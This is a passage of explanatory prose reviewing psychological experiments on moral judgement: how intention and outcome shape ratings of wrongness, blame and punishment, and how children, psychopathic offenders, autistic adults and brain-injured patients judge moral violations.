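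Anyone who regards blame as only a judgement has to explain how a woman can stop blaming her dying father for neglecting her while believing as firmly as ever that he was at fault. A natural explanation is that her anger has gone, or that she has stopped holding the neglect against him. The psychologists' data do not settle this dispute, because all sides can accept that people consider causes, intentions and reasons before they judge someone blameworthy. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) treats communicative blame, in which one person confronts another with a wrong, as the basic form, rather than looking for one feature shared by every case. It explains this form by what it achieves, which is to bring the two people's moral understanding closer together.

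Under the judgement account, an artificial judge could blame Sharon by reaching a graded verdict and supporting it with the right grounds. Strawson's account would require the judge to feel resentment or indignation at what she did, not just sound angry, and to feel indignation it would have to care how people treat one another. For Scanlon, the judge would need a relationship with her, along with expectations and intentions that it could revise. A program that stops lending to someone who has defaulted changes its behaviour, but few would say it had such a relationship with the borrower. To engage in communicative blame, the judge would have to address Sharon in a way that could change how she saw what she had done, and presumably listen to her answer.

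She might still question its right to blame her. Philosophers call the authority that people expect of a blamer "moral standing", and *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* relates it to earlier research on who may speak up about an issue. For example, people consider a country's citizens more legitimate critics of its policies and history than outsiders, and a person's past suffering affects how legitimate their intervention seems. Standing does not depend on being right, so a notorious shoplifter might judge Sharon's case perfectly and still be told he has no right to rebuke her. People could likewise trust a machine's assessment of how much blame she deserves but object if the machine itself reproached her.

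## Experiments on whether people's moral judgements come apart

If people use different information to judge permissibility, wrongness and blame, changing one fact about a case should affect some of these judgements more than others. Psychologists call such a difference a dissociation. To look for one, they write versions of a short case, or vignette, that differ in a single fact, and ask people different questions about them.

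### Varying intention and outcome separately

Outside the laboratory, intention and outcome tend to go together, because people who try to hurt someone often succeed and people who don't try usually hurt nobody. An experimenter can separate them by independently varying whether the agent in a story intends harm and whether harm follows, which produces four types of event.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
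|---|---|---|
| Agent does not intend harm | No violation | Accident |
| Agent intends harm | Attempted violation | Intentional violation |

Malle reports that people condemn intentional violations most, then failed attempts, then accidents, and cases without any violation least. Since people condemn failed attempts more than accidents, intention must count for more than outcome. But the order is the same for wrongness and blame, so a researcher who wants to distinguish the two judgements has to look at how far apart people rate the events.

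Cushman used a finer version of this design in 2008. He divided intention into a belief that the action will cause harm and a desire to cause it, because philosophers disagree about what makes an act intentional. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Versions of the story differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld, whether she thinks the heat will travel along the metal to the hand or thinks nobody will get hurt, and whether the metal burns her partner or the partner happens to let go in time.

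Cushman wrote eight such stories in eight versions each, and every participant read one version of each story on a website. Four groups of 160 people each answered a different question on a seven-point scale: how wrong the agent's behaviour was, how permissible or forbidden it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment the agent deserved. Cushman then averaged the ratings of each version and calculated how much of the variation within the stories came from each fact.

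| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Outcome accounted for about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. The difference was largest for failed attempts. If Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, people reduced their ratings of blame significantly more than their ratings of wrongness. If she burned her partner by accident, ratings of blame rose more than ratings of wrongness. Ratings of punishment followed the same pattern as blame. People using "blame" just to name a cause, as when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, therefore can't explain the result, because "punishment" has no such meaning.

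Belief had the largest influence on all four judgements. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous even if you don't want to hurt anyone. The percentages describe averages over at least ten answers to each vignette. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so people's judgements look more consistent than they are.

Later results are mixed. According to Malle, a 2017 study by Patil and colleagues also found that outcomes affected blame more than they affected judgements of wrongness and permissibility. But Gino and colleagues found in 2009 that outcomes affected judgements of how ethical an act was as much as they affected blame and punishment.

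### One process or two

Cushman proposed that two processes produce these judgements. In the first, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the second they start from an action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. On his account, judgements of wrongness and permissibility come from the second process, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both, which can conflict.

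The percentages alone do not require two processes. Suppose that a single process computes a rating J from three facts, each worth 1 if it is true of the agent and 0 if it is not:

J = a × (believed it would cause harm) + b × (wanted harm) + c × (caused harm)

If people simply made c larger when asked about blame, the averages would be much like those observed. Cushman's data fit a sum of this kind, because combinations of facts explained almost nothing beyond what each fact explained separately. This surprised him because older theories required both a harm and an intention for blame, which implied that Jenny's intentions should have mattered much less when she hurt nobody.

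His stronger evidence comes from a third experiment, with another 480 people. Jenny's partner again lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned by it. Jenny has still caused no harm, and her beliefs and desires are the same as before, so the formula predicts no change. People blamed her markedly less than when nobody got hurt, but their ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

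Cushman calls this "blame blocking". When there is a burn, people look for its cause, find the other piece of metal and clear Jenny, which stops them from considering what she was trying to do. When there is no burn, they have no cause to look for, so they concentrate on her intentions. If the second accident had merely distracted people, their ratings of wrongness should have fallen as far as their ratings of blame.

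He tested the idea again with a story about two runners. Brown wrongly believes that his rival Smith has a deadly allergy to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. In one version, nothing happens. In the other, Smith dies of an allergic reaction to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Among 400 people, 34.5 per cent gave Brown no prison sentence when Smith died, compared with 19.5 per cent when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample of 200, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Those who punished Brown gave similar sentences in both versions.

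A theory that predicts something as odd as a would-be murderer benefiting from his victim's death deserves some credit. But the experiment used only one pair of stories, and Cushman wanted to see it repeated with others. Also, in the published text of the fatal version, Brown is the one allergic to hazelnuts, which is presumably a slip for Smith. If participants read the same text, some may have been confused about what happened.

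Two other kinds of evidence fit the idea of competing processes. Cushman cites a brain-imaging study by him and colleagues that found signs of conflict when people judged accidental harm, which one process would condemn and the other excuse. Kupfer et al. describe experiments in which people who judged harms while doing another demanding task could still tell which harms were accidental, but condemned them more harshly than people without the extra task did. The task did not affect their judgements of failed attempts. Overriding a first reaction to harm apparently takes effort, which isn't needed for failed attempts because they cause no harm.

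### Moral luck

The path model of blame suggests a different explanation for the effect of outcomes. People who hear about the burn may infer that Jenny should have been more careful. Although Cushman wrote that Jenny expected no injury, they may think any welder ought to know that metal conducts heat. Outcomes would then affect blame by changing what people think the agent should have foreseen, and we would not need a separate process for assigning causes to explain the effect.

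Kneer and Machery tested explanations of this kind in *No luck for moral luck* (2019). Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases in which two people do the same thing but only one, by bad luck, causes harm. In the paper's main example, Anna is filling a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub, leaves for five minutes, and returns to find him dead in the water. Beth does the same, but returns to find her son still standing by the tub.

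In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both. Both groups judged how wrong and how permissible it was to leave the boy, and how much blame and punishment the mother deserved. Kneer and Machery expressed the effect of the outcome as d, the difference between the average ratings of Anna and Beth divided by a measure of how widely the ratings varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

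| Judgement | d, each person judging one mother | d, each person judging both | Judged both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The two effects on permissibility were too small to distinguish from chance. When people could compare the mothers, most judged them equally wrong and blameworthy. Kneer and Machery therefore argue that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because it assumes that people consider Anna worse. However, they point out that everyday moral judgement is more like the first experiment, since we usually hear what happened but not what might have happened instead.

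Like Cushman, Kneer and Machery found that punishment depended heavily on the outcome. Unlike him, they found that blame, like wrongness, did not. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference over blame. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy the mother was "for leaving her son alone", which both mothers did, while Cushman asked only how much blame the agent deserved. His broader question lets people blame Jenny for the burn as well as for the welding. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kneer and Machery also asked how much punishment the mother deserved for leaving her son alone, and people still punished Anna more.

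A further experiment with 566 people investigated why the outcome mattered when participants knew about only one mother. They did not think Anna knew or believed more about the danger than Beth, but on average they put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent for Anna and 47 per cent for Beth. They also agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the risk was high. Statistically, the perceived probability explained the difference in judgements of negligence, and these explained part of the difference in judgements of wrongness and punishment. This looks like hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was bound to happen.

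The result supports the path model, but participants gave their moral judgement before they estimated the risk. Some may have raised their estimate to justify a judgement they had already made, as Alicke's theory of culpable control would predict. Negligence also may not explain everything. Kupfer et al. cite Kneer and Machery, and Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, as evidence that bad outcomes also affect moral judgements directly, especially judgements of punishment.

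### Can an action be permissible and wrong?

In Cushman's experiments, permissibility and wrongness were almost indistinguishable. A 2015 trolley study by Malle and colleagues suggests that they can differ. Some participants judged whether throwing the switch was permissible, and 65 per cent said it was. Others learned what the person at the switch had decided and judged whether the decision was morally wrong.

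In the group asked about wrongness, 49 per cent called switching wrong and only 15 per cent thought it was wrong not to switch. In the group asked about permissibility, about 65 per cent called switching permissible, so only about 35 per cent should have called it wrong if "wrong" meant "not permissible". Assuming the two groups were alike, at least 14 per cent of people (65 + 49 − 100) would consider switching both permissible and wrong.

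When participants also explained their answers, those who had judged permissibility mostly mentioned good or bad consequences, while those who had judged wrongness mentioned consequences less often and referred more to norms and to what the agent was thinking. These explanations strengthen the case for a real difference between the two judgements, although people do not always know why they judged as they did. However, participants judged permissibility before the decision and wrongness after it, so part of the gap could come from when the question was asked rather than from the word used.

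Several studies found that the moral term used in a question made little or no difference to people's ratings. O'Hara and colleagues (2010) asked people whether various violations were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and got such similar ratings that they called the influence of wording negligible. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) found no difference between the average ratings for wrong, blame, impermissible, unacceptable and should. Kneer and Machery's results for permissibility, wrongness and blame also look similar.

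Equal average ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that two words express the same judgement. In Cushman's experiments, average ratings of wrongness and blame did not differ significantly, but outcomes affected the two ratings differently. He could see this only because he varied the outcomes. To show that the judgements are the same, a researcher has to vary the facts and find that both sets of ratings change together. Kneer and Machery did vary the outcome, so their results are the more serious challenge to a separation of blame from wrongness.

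Malle offers two reasons why these studies might have missed a difference between permissibility and wrongness. First, they asked about completed actions, which English speakers describe as "wrong" more often than as "permissible", so participants may have treated a question about permissibility as one about wrongness. Second, participants had to answer on rating scales, although people mostly treat permissibility as a yes-or-no question. The trolley study fits this explanation because it asked about permissibility before the action and let people answer yes or no. But the explanation remains a plausible guess until someone runs the experiment Malle calls for, which would systematically vary tense, answer format and information.

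In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya think earlier researchers chose the wrong cases. Most experiments describe serious harms, which people consider both wrong and forbidden. Murray and colleagues instead studied behaviour that is selfish but within a person's rights, which philosophers call suberogatory. For example, a passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together, or a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours.

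In four experiments, 1,438 participants judged such behaviour bad or wrong, but also permissible. They used 100-point scales and judged completed actions, so tense and format had not hidden the difference. The difference also appeared when more was at stake, as when a man refused to share his well with a town during a drought. It did not appear when the same researchers used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others.

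Murray and colleagues also found that the more strongly people believed the agent had a right to act this way, the more permissible they judged the action, but this belief did not predict how wrong they judged it. Their judgements of wrongness depended instead on whether they thought a good or a bad person would do it. This would explain how someone can say "It's his lawn, but he shouldn't do that" without contradicting himself.

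The effects were modest. In the first experiment that asked about wrongness, the average ratings were about 8 points from the centre towards "wrong" and 13 towards "permissible". We can't tell from these averages how many individuals held both opinions, since some participants may have found the behaviour wrong while others found it permissible. Judgements of wrongness also don't always match judgements of character. Malle mentions a study in which people thought that stealing a dead chicken was more immoral than having sex with one, but that the sex showed a worse or more abnormal character.

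Other experiments change the agent instead of the action. Malle cites two studies in which people judged a human or a machine that faced a moral dilemma. Participants granted the two kinds of agent different justifications and their blame varied accordingly, but their judgements of what the agent should do did not vary. This would make sense if a norm applies to a type of action, whoever performs it, while blame also depends on the agent's reasons.

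The evidence on personal relationships is less consistent. Linke (2012) asked people to judge the theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. Malle suggests that judgements of badness mix facts with feelings about the person, whereas judgements of wrongness concern the type of action. However, Kupfer et al. report more recent studies in which people judged the same acts less wrong when relatives or friends committed them than when strangers did. How wrong people find an act therefore probably depends partly on who did it.

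### Speed and revision

If wrongness judgements need less information than blame judgements, people should be able to make them faster. Cameron and colleagues (2017) showed participants single words for morally wrong or neutral actions and asked them to decide quickly which were wrong. Almost 80 per cent of participants could answer in under half a second on average, but they called 32 per cent of the neutral actions wrong and missed 30 per cent of the wrong ones. When participants had up to 800 milliseconds, they took only about 555 milliseconds on average, and these errors fell to 10 and 12 per cent.

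That is much faster than the roughly 1,600 milliseconds for blame, but the two figures are hard to compare. Judging blame requires considering at least an agent and an event, while Cameron's participants only had to recognise a word. Someone might know instantly that "murder" names something wrong and still be slow to recognise a murder disguised as an accident. The experiment shows that people grasp the moral meaning of words quickly, which is only part of what they need to detect a violation in a story.

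Monroe and Malle found that people raise and lower their blame equally readily. After learning a new fact, participants took about 2.5 seconds to judge again, which Malle considers surprisingly fast given how much information they had to integrate.

In another study, Monroe and Malle asked committed supporters of American political parties to judge members of their own side and the other side. According to Kupfer et al., learning that a violation was accidental, or that the person had a good reason, reduced blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. People can therefore use mitigating facts but do not always use them equally. Training may help, since Voiklis and Malle cite a study in which mitigating information changed judges' blame twice as much as students'.

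So far, the updating studies show how people revise blame, but not whether they revise judgements of wrongness differently. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same new facts and compare how both judgements change. Justifications would be a good place to start, because Malle expects them to affect judgements of wrongness as well as blame, but had found no direct evidence of this when he wrote his review.

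### What a vignette can show

Vignettes let an experimenter change one fact and hold the rest of the story constant, which makes them good for testing whether people use that fact. They are less useful for testing whether people can discover it for themselves. Cushman told his participants what Jenny believed and wanted, but in a real workshop they would have had to work it out from her face, her past behaviour and what she said afterwards. Kupfer et al. suspect that people rely even less on intentions outside the laboratory, because intentions are harder to infer there.

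People can also fail to use a fact for several reasons. Someone who condemns an accidental burn as harshly as a deliberate one may not have understood that it was accidental, may have been too busy to take that into account, or may think that people who weld have a strict duty to be careful. Only the first would be a failure to understand the agent's mind. Participants in the experiments with a second task, for example, recognised the accidents but still condemned them severely. To find out which cause is at work, an experimenter has to ask separately what the agent intended and how careful the agent should have been.

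Different communities may also weigh the same facts differently. Kupfer et al. describe a 2016 comparison by Barrett and colleagues in which people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. But the influence of mental states varied with the scenario in every society. In some Pacific societies, people hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and observers of their disputes report that they discuss actions and consequences more than intentions. Giving intentions little weight may therefore reflect a local norm rather than an inability to understand them. These findings concern how much intentions count. Researchers would have to ask people in these communities about both wrongness and blame to find out whether the two judgements also differ there, and the local languages may not divide moral criticism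 as English does.

A dissociation is evidence that people use information differently for two judgements. It doesn't by itself show that the mind contains two separate systems, since one process could give the same facts different weights for each judgement. That is why Cushman's argument for two processes relies heavily on blame blocking. Failure to find a dissociation is also inconclusive if the researcher used only cases in which both judgements would be expected to agree, such as testing whether people distinguish "wrong" from "forbidden" by asking only about murders.

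The wording of the question determines which information is relevant to the answer, and therefore which capacity the experiment measures. Suppose a participant ignores whether Jenny's partner was burned. If he was asked how wrong her behaviour was, he answered much as most of Cushman's participants did. If he was asked how much punishment she should receive, ignoring the burn would be unusual, and might mean that he overlooked the harm or that he rejects punishing people for bad luck. The wording of a question about blame matters too, because he is more likely to consider the burn if asked how much blame she deserves "for what happened" than if asked how much she deserves for welding.

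Researchers can also change the task unintentionally. In studies of moral dilemmas, some researchers ask "Is it permissible to do this?" and others ask "Would you do this?" Malle reports that the two questions produce different patterns of answers, because the second requires people to imagine making a decision. A person who thinks it is permissible to sacrifice one life for several may still predict that she could not bring herself to do it. Researchers who count her "no" as a judgement that the action is forbidden would misrepresent her view, and they could make the same mistake with an AI model.

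## Recognising right and wrong: evidence from children and patients

Healthy adults use several capacities at once when they judge a case, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes. Children develop some of these capacities earlier than others, and some patients have lost or never developed one of them while the rest work normally. Psychologists study both groups to find out whether someone can, for example, recognise a wrong without weighing intentions or caring about the victim.

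### The moral/conventional task

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to investigate whether children understand that some acts are wrong in themselves while others only break a local rule. He and others, including Judith Smetana, who worked with preschool children, developed the moral/conventional task. The experimenter describes a violation and asks four kinds of question, which Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, set out as follows:

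- **Seriousness:** is the act wrong, and how bad is it?
- **Authority:** would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- **Generality:** would it also be wrong in other places and at other times?
- **Justification:** why is it wrong?

Most children say that it is wrong to push another child off a swing, that it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and that it is wrong because the other child gets hurt. Most also say that it is wrong to talk in class without being called on, but that this would be fine if the teacher had no rule against it. Researchers treat the answers about the swing as the sign that a child recognises a moral wrong. To pass the test, a child must answer differently about the two acts, so a child who said that both were wrong whatever the teacher allowed would fail.

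Children can distinguish moral from conventional violations by 39 months, according to Blair, Marsh and colleagues in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, citing Smetana. Researchers have found the same pattern in many countries. The question about authority matters more than the one about seriousness, because some conventional violations are worse than some moral ones. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that pinching someone hurts but is plausibly less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour.

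A child could pass the task by remembering which acts upset adults. Smetana tested this in 1985 with an act that no child had heard of. Participants treated "dool" as a moral violation when told that X had "done dool" and made Y cry, but as a conventional one when told that the teacher had scolded X for it. They must have used the consequences of the act, since the word meant nothing to them. But crying is an obvious consequence, and the task doesn't show whether a young child could identify a victim in a story that leaves the harm unstated.

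### From outcomes to intentions

In the schoolyard stories, the child who does the harm usually means to do it. In 1932, the psychologist Jean Piaget used stories about accidental harm instead. One boy opens a door and breaks fifteen cups behind it. Another breaks one cup while trying to get jam he isn't supposed to have. Younger children tended to consider the first boy naughtier because he had broken more cups, while older children paid more attention to what each boy was trying to do.

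Piaget's stories compare a large accident with a small one that happens during a misdeed, which makes it hard to say how much intention counts. Later researchers varied intention and outcome separately. Cushman and colleagues found in 2013 that children rely increasingly on intention between the ages of four and eight. This change appears first when they judge how naughty someone is, and later when they judge how much punishment he deserves. Similarly, in Cushman's experiments with adults, outcomes affect judgments of punishment much more than judgments of wrongness.

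Younger children may judge accidents harshly because they don't recognise them as accidents. Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a pupil who throws away a paper bag while tidying up, not knowing a classmate's cupcake is inside. To see this as an accident, a child has to understand that the pupil has a false belief about the bag. Children who failed a standard test of false belief were more likely to think the pupil had meant harm. A child who thinks this and condemns the pupil is taking intention into account but is mistaken about what the pupil intended.

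The wording of the question also affects the age at which children seem to shift from judging by outcome to judging by intention. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) repeated earlier studies with children aged four to eight and with adults. When asked the original question, whether the act was acceptable, even the adults judged mostly by outcome. When the researchers reworded the question to focus on what the person had done, intention counted for considerably more. The original question had therefore made both children and adults look less mature than they were.

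Despite these difficulties, children can tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention some years before they reliably excuse accidents. Passing the moral/conventional task is therefore evidence of only some of the abilities adults use to make moral judgments.

### Psychopathic offenders

People with psychopathy have little empathy or guilt and often behave antisocially, but they have no general difficulty with reasoning. Psychologists usually diagnose the disorder with a checklist that scores people on their emotional traits and conduct. The psychologist James Blair had a theory of why psychopaths might also be unable to recognise moral wrongs.

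According to the theory, most children find other people's sad and frightened faces unpleasant. A child who sees someone cry after being hit comes to associate that unpleasantness with hitting, and eventually finds even the thought of hitting unpleasant, even if a teacher allows it. In psychopaths this learning fails, so hitting should seem to them like talking in class, which is wrong only because of a rule. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that an aversion to suffering is not enough to produce a judgement that somebody has done wrong. Earthquakes also cause distress, and people think they are bad but not morally wrong.

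Blair tested the theory in 1995 with ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish moral from conventional violations, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair had predicted they would say that hitting would be fine if the rules allowed it. Instead, they said that both hitting and talking in class would be wrong whatever the rules were.

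Blair suggested that the men treated every rule as sacred because they wanted to look reformed in the hope of an earlier release. This is plausible, but if Blair is right, their answers did not reveal what they thought. As Levy notes, the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all norms as moral. They could also come from people who understood the distinction and chose to hide that they did.

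In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of violations and asked which would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the offenders that exactly half would be, so the best way to make a good impression was to answer correctly rather than condemn every act. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

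This conclusion is weaker than the claim that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge. Some components of the psychopathy score did predict performance, including, according to Levy, the emotional one. Levy also thinks the new format made the task easier, because an offender who was unsure about the last few items could place them by counting. His main objection is that Blair asked whether an act was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked which acts most people would consider wrong. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a society whose morality she rejects. A psychopath might likewise have learned how other people use moral words without believing that hurting someone is wrong, and anyone who tests a language model has to deal with the same possibility.

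Studies of younger offenders also have mixed results. Dolan and Fullam's *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low scores. When the rules were in force, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional violations equally well, although the high scorers found both kinds more permissible than the low scorers did. When the experimenters said that the rules no longer applied, the high scorers distinguished them less well than the medium scorers. A difference should appear here if psychopathy weakens the sense that some acts are wrong even without a rule, but the high scorers differed only from the medium scorers, so the result only partly supports Blair. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality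 and Social Psychology, describes a similar result, in which young offenders with psychopathic traits sorted the violations correctly but rated the moral ones as less serious than other teenagers did.

### Harm outside the schoolyard

All this research assumes that the task measures a real distinction. Kelly and colleagues noticed that researchers had tested the distinction with a very narrow range of harms. Blair asked even adults who had committed serious crimes about the sort of thing children do to each other in a playground.

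Kelly and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,635 adults, using harms from adult life as well as hitting and hair pulling. In one story, a sergeant who trains American commandos hurts them during simulated interrogations. Participants said whether this was OK when the Pentagon had forbidden it and when it had not. If harm always produced the moral pattern, the prohibition should have made little difference.

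| Act | "OK" when not prohibited | "OK" when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing trainees in a simulated interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Participants did not always generalise their judgements across time either. Many thought it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004, even though the sailor got five lashes in both cases.

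Other researchers had already found the opposite exception, that people sometimes treat an apparently harmless act as a moral violation. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that poorer participants in Brazil and the United States seriously condemned privately cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and Nichols found that people treat disgusting breaches of etiquette much like moral wrongs. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the answers do not reliably fall into two patterns, and that there was growing reason for substantial scepticism about the main conclusions drawn from the task. They added that Blair's inferences about psychopaths and autistic people therefore need careful scrutiny.

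For whipping, prisoner abuse and hair pulling, the figures are less damaging than this suggests, because at least 78 per cent of participants rejected the act even when nobody had prohibited it. The experiment also contained no ordinary conventional violations, such as talking in class, so it can't show that people treat any of these harms the way they treat those violations. Kelly and colleagues report that the order of the stories affected the answers in most of the sets.

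Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza replied in 2009 that permission can change what kind of act a harm is. Commandos who train under known rules may have agreed to rough treatment, but a sergeant who breaks those rules wrongs them. Sousa and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, asked participants to explain their answers, and found that people mostly condemn a harm regardless of authority when they also see it as unjust or as violating someone's rights. Their reply saves part of Turiel's position but gives up the simpler claim that harm alone is enough for people to condemn an act in this way. Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered the criticism in *On the Morality of Harm*.

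People who condemn apparently harmless violations may not see them as harmless. Royzman et al. (2011) report that perceived harm was a better predictor than negative feeling of whether people moralised two such acts, spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. If so, people might still be following Turiel's rule but disagreeing with the experimenter about who gets hurt.

When a patient passes the schoolyard version of the task, the safest conclusion is that they can recognise plain cases of one person hurting another. They might still fail to recognise a wrong in an army, a prison or a marriage. Failing the task is harder to interpret, because a patient can have an unusual view of authority and still recognise harm.

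### Autism

Many autistic people have difficulty working out what others believe or intend. According to Blair and colleagues, autistic children still pass the moral/conventional task, which suggests that recognising moral wrongs does not depend heavily on this ability. A child who struggles with it can apparently still grasp that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says.

Autistic people have more trouble with unstated norms. In one story that Blair and colleagues describe, a man in a park hears a stranger's baby crying and checks its nappy in case it is hurt. Most people find this deeply inappropriate because they imagine what the baby's mother would think if she came back. The man means well, so someone who considers only his motives won't see the problem. Blair and colleagues suggest that autistic participants don't represent the mother's mistaken belief that he is a threat, and therefore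 don't expect her to be angry.

Zalla and colleagues (2011) gave autistic adults a version of the moral/conventional task that also included disgusting acts. They distinguished moral from conventional violations on the questions about permissibility, seriousness and authority, as Blair's children had. But they rarely cited anyone's welfare to justify their answers, and they rated conventional and disgusting violations as more serious than the comparison group did. An experimenter who recorded only their answers about authority would have found nothing unusual.

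Moran and colleagues (2011) studied how autistic adults judge accidental harm. In a typical story from this line of research, a woman puts white powder from a jar labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. A small group of autistic adults judged such accidents more harshly than a comparison group did, but the two groups judged deliberate harms and failed attempts the same way. The autistic adults had done as well as other people on a test of false beliefs, so they could probably tell that the woman thought the powder was sugar. Moran and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults gave her innocent belief too little weight against the death, but these adults may instead have thought her negligent for not checking the jar.

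### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps process emotion. People who suffer damage there as adults often have blunted feelings and make poor social decisions. They learned their community's norms before the injury, so they differ from psychopaths, whose emotional deficits start early in life.

Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six of these patients, to people with damage elsewhere in the brain and to healthy people. The patients answered most dilemmas as the other groups did. But when someone had to harm one person directly to save several, as in the footbridge case, the patients endorsed the harm more often. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies with the same result. It also reports that healthy people whose skin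 shows a stronger electrical response to such dilemmas, a sign of emotional arousal, are less likely to endorse the harm, and that the patients show no such response before endorsing it.

A general lack of emotion cannot explain both the patients' cool calculation about the footbridge and their behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes how such patients refused unfair offers more often than other people, although this cost them money. The game involved real money, whereas the patients' answers about the footbridge can't be checked against what they would do in a real case.

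The theory that emotion competes with deliberate calculation in these dilemmas has another problem. According to the critique *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the six patients had damage in an area that the theory associates with decisions for the greater good, so they should have made fewer of these decisions if the theory were right.

Damage to other brain regions can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients rejected sacrifices more often than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal. Unusual answers to dilemmas can therefore come from damage to different regions.

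Young and colleagues (2010) tested how nine patients with ventromedial damage judged failed attempts to harm, such as a woman putting sugar in coffee because she believes it is poison. Healthy people condemn her severely. The patients judged such attempts, including attempted murder, as more permissible than the comparison groups did. The stories stated what the woman believed, so the patients did not have to infer it. Young and colleagues proposed that the patients fail to react emotionally to something as abstract as an intention when there is no visible harm. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that these patients also judge accidents mainly by their outcomes.

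Samples of six and nine patients are very small, and natural injuries rarely follow the boundaries of a brain region. Researchers can be fairly confident that the damage changes some judgements, because several groups found similar effects, but they know much less about which capacity it changes.

### Similar verdicts from different processes

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave stories of the same kind to 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic offenders. The groups differed only in judging accidents, which the psychopathic offenders found more permissible. Together with the other studies, this lets us compare each group's judgments with the usual judgments of healthy adults or similar offenders.

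| Group | Failed attempts | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Young children | More lenient | Harsher |
| Autistic adults | No difference found | Harsher |
| Patients with ventromedial damage | More lenient | Harsher, according to a review |
| Psychopathic offenders | No difference found | More lenient |

Young and colleagues explain the psychopaths' leniency by a weak response to the victim's suffering. Most people who hear that the friend has died feel an urge to condemn someone, and have to weigh it against the woman's innocent belief. Someone who doesn't feel that urge can judge her leniently without weighing the two. Children excuse accidents more as they grow up, so the same leniency in a child would look like maturity, and a researcher who saw only the ratings might conclude that psychopaths are unusually good at taking intentions into account.

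A normal verdict can come from an unusual process. Three people might say it is wrong to punch a stranger. One is distressed at the thought of the stranger's pain, another has learned that people call punching wrong, and the third knows that it is against the law. Only a case in which these considerations lead to different verdicts will show which one a person relies on. The authority question was an attempt to provide such a case, because the law can change while the pain stays the same, but someone who has learned how other people answer it can still give the normal answer.

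*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that people with high and low psychopathy scores gave similar judgements about physically injuring someone to achieve a goal. But low scorers found it less acceptable to frighten someone with a threat, while high scorers judged threats no differently from acts that neither frightened nor hurt anyone. The experiment would have missed this difference if it had asked only about injuries. Children learn that injuring people is wrong, but seeing what is wrong with a threat that causes no injury may require understanding that fear is itself bad for the victim, and psychopathy impairs the recognition of fear.

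### From judging to acting

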